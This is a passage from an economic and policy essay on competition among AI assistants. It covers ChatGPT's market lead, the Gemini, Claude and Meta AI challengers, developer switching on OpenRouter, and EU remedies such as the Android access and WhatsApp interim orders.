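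In a second feedback loop, which doesn't depend on users, a company with better AI uses it to build the next version faster and could pull further ahead each time. Korinek and Vipra saw early signs of this in 2024, when Google said that AI was producing more than a quarter of its new code. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. If one company gained much more from this than the others, its assistant could become dominant through quality alone. For now several companies have strong models, so the loop may speed them all up.

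The cost of training also limits the number of competitors. The research group Epoch AI put the computing cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on the leading models had grown about threefold a year. At that rate a comparable training run would cost almost $4 billion in 2026. A company pays this once, however many people use the model, so the training cost per user is lowest for the firm with the most users.

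The cost of entering the market is growing, but so is the market, which allows more firms to cover that cost. It's unclear which will grow faster. So far, money has been enough to get in. xAI, for example, had a model in the top three of a popular ranking 17 months after its founding. The barrier is therefore lower for companies with rich owners than for others.

### Android, WhatsApp, Windows and Siri

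Google can put Gemini in front of people who never looked for an assistant. Huang credits Gemini's gains in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea to its place on Android phones and in Google's other services. eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* argues that rivals with their own search engines, operating systems and shops offer something ChatGPT can't match at scale.

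Other companies with the same advantage have done less well. Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, and Microsoft has put Copilot into Windows, yet Europa Press lists Meta AI among the assistants with less than 5 percent of users each. Sensor Tower may be missing questions typed inside WhatsApp, since it counts each assistant's own app and website. Meta also announced in October 2025 that it would bar rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service from January 2026, which takes a channel away from them regardless of their quality.

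Apple has turned to rivals' models for Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant. It connected ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024, and in January 2026 it and Google announced that Gemini models would help run a new version. Someone who asks Siri a question may not know or care whose model answers it. Such a deal can bring Google revenue and usage without adding to Gemini's user count.

Distribution doesn't explain how ChatGPT took the lead, because OpenAI had no phone, browser or search engine when ChatGPT launched. Nor does it explain the growth of Claude, the fastest-growing challenger in 2026. Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4 to nearly 14 percent in the year to May, without an operating system or social network behind it. Distribution best explains Gemini's growth, but Google also greatly improved its models over the same period, so we can't credit all of that growth to Android.

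### Free versions and advertising

Most people use AI assistants for free. About 7 percent of ChatGPT's users have a paid plan, compared with 13 percent of Claude's, according to Europa Press. A newcomer therefore can't win most users by charging less, just as it couldn't in search.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and Huang reports that the number of ads shown rose more than sevenfold from March to May. If advertisers pay more per user to reach a larger audience, as they did in the earlier search example, the market leader will have more to spend on quality or default positions. Companies without advertising have to charge a larger share of their users. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude's average monthly revenue per American mobile user rose from less than $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026.

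Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) describes the three leading companies as a scale leader, one with a wider ecosystem, and one in a premium niche. The consultancy says all three can do well at once because a rival's launch seems to attract new users as well as draw existing ones from competitors. ChatGPT could therefore lose market share while gaining users.

The growth of ChatGPT's challengers may not last. Downloads of AI apps in Asia fell by 3.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the first decline there, according to *ChatGPT's market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026). Once most people have an assistant, challengers will have to win users from one another or from ChatGPT, and habit will protect the leader more than it does now.

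### What happens when switching is almost free

Economists have better data on the businesses that build products on language models than on the people who chat with them. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send the same request to hundreds of models and pay by the *token*, a piece of text about the size of a syllable. To switch models there, a developer changes little more than the model's name.

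New models reached a stable level of use within a few weeks but drew little use away from rival companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of the leading models from other companies showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon became the most used of the comparable models without visibly reducing use of the others. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a later workshop, also reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from another company's users.

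Developers also kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was cheaper and scored higher on a coding test. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4 percent, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, had a stronger brand, or worked better with particular coding tools. Google also limited how much developers could use the first, free version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which must have reduced its use.

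*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to all of 2025 and added records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The leading company on OpenRouter changed repeatedly. Anthropic peaked at half of all tokens early in the year, Google had just over 40 percent by the middle, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August. The ten most used models in December accounted for about 60 percent of use, and none of them existed in February.

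The number of companies with their own models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 over the year. Almost all the newcomers released open models, which anyone can download and run. The number of companies making closed models, which only their makers and licensed partners can offer, stayed at 10 from April onward.

The price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with equal performance scores, but their share of use fell from a peak of 45 percent in August to a quarter in December. Either customers pay for something the scores don't measure, or they undervalue the open models.

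Several companies often host the same open model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 1 percent gains only about 1.1 percent more use. The gain would be far larger if customers always chose the cheapest host, and differences between models can't explain why they don't, because the model is the same. Hosts do differ in speed and reliability, which the estimate tries to account for, and OpenRouter chooses the host for some requests. Even so, the weak response to price looks like inertia in a market where switching takes seconds.

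The evidence on multi-homing is mixed. Fradkin found that four popular apps each used several models, though each user of an app may stick to one model. In the Azure records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to nearly 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most of those firms still concentrated more than 90 percent of their use on a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign that the firms were experimenting.

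These studies are a limited guide to ChatGPT. They cover requests that other companies' software sends to the models, and leave out people who use an assistant through its maker's own app, as most ChatGPT users do. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, calls the platform a representative cross-section of how people use language models. Demirer and colleagues are rightly more cautious, because nearly half of recent use was programming and a disproportionate share of customers were start-ups. Azure mostly offered OpenAI's models in these years. None of the studies assigned models to customers at random, so something else may have changed in the weeks around a release. Three of the four researchers on the larger study also work for Microsoft or Amazon.

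Developers could switch easily and watched quality closely, and the leading company among them changed several times in a year. ChatGPT has led among consumers for four years, even though the company with the best model changed many times. Developers may notice quality more than other people do, but they also have no chat history to lose and no favourite app.

### Does the best model get the most users?

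Much of OpenAI's early lead came from the quality of its models. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4.

The ranking comes from people who compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. An updated ChatGPT model was still first that month, with 1,340 points to Gemini's 1,303, which implies that people would prefer ChatGPT's answer about 55 times in 100. Two months later, ChatGPT had almost five times Gemini's share of app use. When both products are free, a small lead in quality can win a large share, but only if people agree on which is better, and here they disagreed almost half the time.

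Two years later the order had changed. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. In September, Claude had less than 10 percent of sessions and ChatGPT had over 81 percent. If users chose assistants by these rankings, the two shares would be much closer.

Rankings may miss what most users value. Artificial Analysis tests the hardest tasks and ranked Claude at its highest setting, which most free users probably never see. People who want a recipe or a polite email may get an equally good answer from any of the leading assistants. Even among the developers in the OpenRouter data, 90 percent of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on Artificial Analysis' index, when the best model scored above 0.7. Users also chose much weaker models for translation than for programming. So a lead at the top of the rankings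 may matter little to the average user, and once the products are good enough, people choose between them for other reasons.

Habit is one of those other things, and it may help explain how the market has grown. ChatGPT has kept gaining users while its share of users has fallen, which suggests that rivals are mostly attracting newcomers and people adding a second assistant, as would be expected if habit kept existing users from switching. Quicken similarly kept a large lead in market share after Microsoft Money had matched its quality. But the figures for ChatGPT would look the same if its users stayed because they were content with it. Sunil also cites a report that Claude keeps users at nearly the same rate as ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's hold on its users may not be unusual.

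The distribution account is strongest for Gemini and weakest for ChatGPT, the market leader. It predicts that ChatGPT will keep losing ground as Google, Apple, Meta and Microsoft build assistants into the devices and programs people already use. ChatGPT's renewed growth in sessions since July 2026 is evidence against that prediction, though Graphite's figures probably leave out many of the questions people ask through a phone's own assistant or a search box.

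The evidence best fits a mix of early quality and later habit. ChatGPT won its first users with a clearly better product, and most of them have had no strong reason to switch since. How much of this is habit is still unknown, but a paid trial like the one Allcott and colleagues ran on search could measure it. Researchers would pay a random group of ChatGPT users to use Claude or Gemini for two weeks, then ask them to choose an assistant. If most went back, the reason would be either preference or their saved history. Transferring that history for half of the group would show which.

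## What rules for AI assistants can draw from this evidence

Regulators have acted without waiting for a trial of that kind. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back into WhatsApp, and in July it ordered Google to open Android to them and to share its search data. Each order depends on a view of what makes a product dominant, which can be tested against the evidence from search, browsers and messengers.

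Google had the leading search engine and also owned many of the places where people search. OpenAI leads in assistants but owns no phone operating system or messaging network, and the companies that do own them are its challengers. A rule that limits what Google or Meta can do with a phone or a messenger may therefore help the largest assistant more than the small ones.

### Exclusive contracts

A ban on exclusive distribution is meant for markets where one firm has bought up the routes to users and users rarely look beyond what their device offers. The American remedies order already bars Google from exclusive contracts for the Gemini app. In July 2026 the EU's top court upheld a €4.1 billion fine over the way Google licensed Android to phone makers, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. The Commission decided that case in 2018, four years before ChatGPT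 appeared.

The evidence from search suggests that banning exclusivity alone changes little. Google's share hardly moved in Europe, where it could still pay phone makers, but fell much further in Turkey, where it could not. Under the new European rules for Android, phone makers may still choose which apps are the defaults and charge for the position, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

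It may be right for rules on AI assistants to stop short of banning all payments for placement on phones. A full ban would also prevent OpenAI or Anthropic from paying to reach people who would never look for their assistants. The risk of allowing payments is that Google could outbid them with its profits from search.

### Choice screens

Choice screens are based on the assumption that people keep a default out of inattention and would pick something else if asked. Most American Google users who had to choose picked Google again, while Russians, who already knew Yandex, switched to it in large numbers.

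ChatGPT is at least as familiar to phone owners as Yandex was to Russians. A choice screen for assistants on Android might therefore get more people to switch than the European search screens did, but many would probably switch to ChatGPT, the market leader. Smaller assistants could still gain a lot relative to their size, as Firefox did. People usually see a choice screen when they set up a phone, which they may keep for years, but the ranking of the best AI models changes every few months, so their choice could soon be out of date.

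The EU's Digital Markets Act requires a choice screen for virtual assistants as well as for browsers and search engines, but only for assistants that the European Commission has designated. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Search, Android and Chrome among Google's designated services, but no assistant.

Britain has concentrated on search. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the authority set rules for the company. The status covers the AI-written answers in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the authority proposed choice screens on Android phones and in Chrome, and a way for publishers to keep their articles out of the AI answers.

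### A trial first, then a choice

Giving people a rival product for two weeks and then asking them to choose assumes they underrate the rival. In the simulation for search, this cut Google's share by about 15 percentage points without making users worse off on average. Neither of the Commission's July decisions on Google includes such a trial.

The idea doesn't transfer well to AI assistants in one respect. Bing works about as well on the first day as on the fourteenth, but an assistant that remembers its user gets better as it learns about them. Someone moved to a new assistant would compare one that has two weeks of their history with one that has two years of it, and would underrate the new one as a result. A forced switch could also interrupt tasks that the old assistant was handling, such as managing the person's calendar.

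Compulsion is also less necessary because the main assistants have free versions that people can try alongside the one they already use. A regulator could still learn a lot from a small voluntary test that offered buyers of new phones a randomly chosen assistant for two weeks and then let them pick. The results would show how many people hold mistaken beliefs about the rivals, which nobody has measured for assistants.

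### Access to Android

Access rules assume that the owner of a phone system or messenger can hold rivals back however good their products are. An assistant needs more access to a phone than a search engine does, because it has to read the screen and operate other apps to book a taxi or answer a message.

Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, describes how Android reserved these abilities for Gemini. Holding down the home button opened Google's services, and only Google's wake words, such as "Hey Google", could use the chip that listens while the phone is asleep. Only the default assistant could read Android's central store of data from a person's apps. Since only one assistant can be the default, a rival could not use that store alongside Gemini.

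The July decision requires Google to give other assistants access to 11 such features free of charge. The access must work as well as Google's own, and Google may not reserve it for the default assistant. Several assistants will eventually be able to listen for their own wake words on one phone, so people could use one for messages and another for shopping. About 60 percent of European mobile users have an Android phone.

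A few missing features can matter a great deal, as missing apps did for Windows Phone. Suppose Gemini can operate all ten of a person's apps and a rival can operate nine. If each errand involves three different apps picked at random, the rival can finish only 70 percent of errands. A person who wants errands done will choose Gemini even if the rival reasons better.

But so far there is little evidence that access decides this market. ChatGPT took the lead without any of these features, when people used assistants mainly for conversation. Microsoft put Copilot into Windows, but it won few users. Scott Morton argues that Android matters because each person carries only one phone, which is true, but that phone can hold several assistants. The order is therefore a precaution in case people come to want mostly assistants that act for them.

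Google objects mainly on security grounds, warning that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass the phone's safety guardrails (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). An assistant that can read every app and press every button would do serious damage if an attacker took control of it. The Commission partly accepted this objection. For the five most sensitive features, including operating other apps, Google may limit access to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent bodies will certify the assistants, and Google must decide on each application within four weeks.

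Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement for giving Google back some of the discretion that the April draft had removed. The worry is reasonable, since a company that profits from refusing rivals has a motive to find them unsafe. But the April draft also allowed conditions for access, and some security test is hard to avoid. Much depends on the terms, and Google must publish a draft of them by February 2027.

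Timing may weaken the order more than certification does. According to Scott Morton, the April draft would have opened most features by January 2027, but the final decision gives Google until August 2027, and until August 2028 to support several wake words at once. Gemini is growing quickly in the meantime. If the features arrive only with the next version of Android, phones that never receive it will stay closed to rival assistants, much as Europe's 2020 search choice screen never reached people who kept their old phones.

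The decision is binding, but the procedure behind it does not allow for fines. The Commission can fine Google separately for breaking the same law, and did so a week later over other conduct (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google has challenged both July decisions at the EU's General Court (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

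Access rules can also deprive users of new features. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would delay its new AI version of Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act. Scott Morton reports that the Commission had told Apple to give rival assistants equivalent access if it wanted to offer the new Siri there. She expects Apple to comply once Android phones offer a wide choice of assistants. Until it does, iPhone owners in the EU have neither the new Siri nor rival assistants with equivalent access.

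### Access to WhatsApp

WhatsApp is a full network monopoly, so the question there is whether Meta can use it to win the market for AI assistants, which has almost no network effect of its own. Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT and other assistants on WhatsApp the same way they message friends.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Meta builds its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp |
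| July 2025 | Italy's competition authority opens an investigation |
| October 2025 | Meta announces a ban on rival general-purpose assistants |
| December 2025 | Italy orders Meta to suspend the ban; the Commission opens its own case |
| January 2026 | The ban takes effect |
| March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee |
| June 2026 | The Commission orders Meta to restore free access; Italy closes its case |

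The Italian authority acted about two months after the announcement, as its press release *Meta AI* (2025) shows, while the Commission took nearly eight months. Brazil also won an exemption for its users before the Commission opened its case, according to Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Meta* reports that Italy closed its investigation in June because the Commission had extended its own investigation to cover Italy.

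The Commission's order is an *interim measure*, in force until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), such a measure requires a breach of competition law that is apparent at first sight and an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The Commission had last used this power in 2019.

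*EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta accused the Commission of letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, calling this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta's objection to the price is reasonable, because carrying millions of conversations costs money. The Commission told Google to charge a price for search data based on its costs, but for WhatsApp it restored the terms Meta had offered before the ban. The Commission also found Meta's fee too high for rivals to sustain, but Chan notes that the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, gave no details.

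The Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. How much a rival needs WhatsApp probably depends on its size. ChatGPT has over a billion users of its own and can do without it. A place in an app that people already open every day is worth far more to small assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which Ribera (2026) also mentioned in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*.

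The Italian authority also justified urgency by citing "unrepeatable" opportunities to train AI models at this stage and Meta's exclusive access to an enormous user base, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The evidence on data from search engines and AI models gives this argument little support. Meta AI's small share, despite its place in WhatsApp, also suggests that Meta was not about to take over the market.

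The order is still easy to defend, because it only requires Meta to return to its earlier practice. However, a court may block it. In 2001 the Commission ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales, to license its data format to rivals. A court suspended that order within months, and the Commission later withdrew it.

### Portable memory

Rules on portable memory are based on the assumption that people stay with an assistant because leaving means losing what it knows about them. In the earlier example, a user lost 90 minutes by switching to a slightly better rival, which needed 18 weeks to make up for that time. If the user could carry their history across and lose only 15 minutes, the rival would need three weeks.

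In theory, portability should help rival assistants more than rival messengers. In the messaging example, abolishing the switching cost would have lowered the quality lead a rival needs to win a lone user only from 9 to 8, because the network effect accounted for the rest. An assistant has almost no network effect, so the switching cost accounts for most of the lead a rival needs.

The evidence from search suggests that portable memory would help less in practice. Most people stayed with Google even though changing the default search engine took almost no effort, because they thought Google was better or never considered switching. Portable memory helps only people who are already thinking about leaving. It should matter most to heavy users with long histories, who are also the most likely to pay.

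European data protection law already entitles people to a machine-readable copy of personal data they have given a company. European regulators interpret this right as excluding data the company has inferred, and an assistant's summary of someone's habits is largely inference. Extending the right to these summaries would help users, but a summary can contain a person's health, debts and family quarrels in one file, and making that file easy to export also makes it easier to steal.

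A one-time transfer of memories helps people who switch assistants, but people who use two assistants need the memories to stay in sync. The Android order partly meets this need by requiring Google to let other assistants read data from several of its apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps, if the user agrees. Assistants that can read the same email, calendar and documents start with much of the same information.

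### Sharing search data

Assistants search the web, so the quality of their answers depends partly on the quality of search. In its second July decision, the Commission assumes that Google's lead in search depends on its users' data and could carry over to Gemini. The Knight-Georgetown Institute takes the same view in its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), and expects shared data to reduce the barriers that scale and network effects create.

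Google's earlier search data offer left out 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, and almost nobody took it up. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* on search data now require Google to share, from January 2027, what people search for, which results they see and what they click, at a price close to its costs. Chatbots that search the web qualify if they have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and pass a privacy audit. Each company can receive the data for up to five years and may use them to improve its search but not to train general-purpose AI models.

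Allcott and colleagues estimate that even all of Google's data would raise Bing's click rate only slightly. The data Google shares in Europe will be less complete, because Google must remove queries that contain rare terms, such as names and addresses. This protects people's privacy, but it also removes some of the data most useful to small search engines, which have the least experience with uncommon searches.

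The click rate is a poor guide to how much search data would help an assistant. People tend to click the top link, so the order of results matters, but an assistant can read ten pages before it answers and only needs the right page to be among them. Data that help a company decide which sites to index could therefore help an assistant more than they helped Bing, or less if the company already buys results from a large search engine. Nobody has published a test of this. OpenAI could also benefit, so data that weaken Google's hold on search might strengthen the leading assistant.

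### Mergers and partnerships

Merger review is based on the idea that a leading company can keep its position by buying whatever might replace it. Such purchases are hard to undo later. In the case against Meta, the market had changed so much by the time of the ruling that the judge did not find a monopoly. But an acquired product can still fail, as Skype and Nokia's phones did under Microsoft.

AI companies often form partnerships instead of merging, which makes their deals harder for regulators to review. Britain's competition authority spent more than a year examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and concluded in March 2025 that it did not count as a merger under British law.

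The most important partnership for assistants is between Apple and Google. Apple will base its next models on Gemini and reportedly pay Google about $1 billion a year, according to Scott Morton. Google already pays Apple far more than that for search, so by raising those payments it could in effect pay Apple to use Gemini. She wants the Commission to investigate, because Gemini could end up with a privileged place on both iPhones and Android phones.

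Her case is plausible but depends on contract terms that few outsiders have seen. Apple has kept its link to ChatGPT, and a company that buys a model can replace it more easily than users can replace an assistant. The contract would be dangerous if it barred Apple from using other models or made the search payments depend on choosing Gemini. She also argues that if Siri runs on Gemini, Apple must give other assistants the same access to the iPhone as Siri gets. That access would limit the harm even if the contract stands.

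### Acting early or waiting

One argument for acting early is that later enforcement takes years. Eight years passed between the Android fine and the final ruling, and Google still has about 90 percent of web search. Ribera warned that without an interim order, the market for AI assistants could tip before her officials finished their investigation. Scott Morton argues that preventing a monopoly costs much less than trying to undo one a decade later, and expects Google to repeat in AI what it did in search.

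The case for waiting to regulate AI assistants is that nobody knows which company to worry about. ChatGPT has been losing share among users, and the leading supplier of models to developers has kept changing, both without a regulator stepping in. Earlier leaders such as Nokia and Hotmail also lost to rivals. If a regulator had tried to weaken ChatGPT in 2024, it might have helped Google take over the market.

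The fear of tipping is also less convincing for assistants than for messengers, because assistants have only weak network effects so far. The stronger argument for early rules is that owners of phones and messengers can block better products, as Microsoft did and Meta later tried to do. This argument supports rules on access and exclusive contracts, but not choosing a default for people.

The rules also differ in how much harm a mistake would do. If Meta's rivals turn out not to need WhatsApp, the order will have cost Meta some money. If Android's features prove dangerous in other companies' hands, users will be harmed, so certification and a slow start make more sense there. A forced default does the most damage when it is wrong. In the search simulation, it mainly hurt people who never change their settings. They could lose more with an assistant, because they would also lose their saved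 history.

The Android order applies in the EU but has no equivalent in the United States, so researchers will also be able to measure its effect. From August 2027 they can compare how fast rival assistants grow on Android phones inside and outside the EU, as others did for Firefox after the browser choice screen. If growth stays similar, access to the phone was not what held the rivals back.
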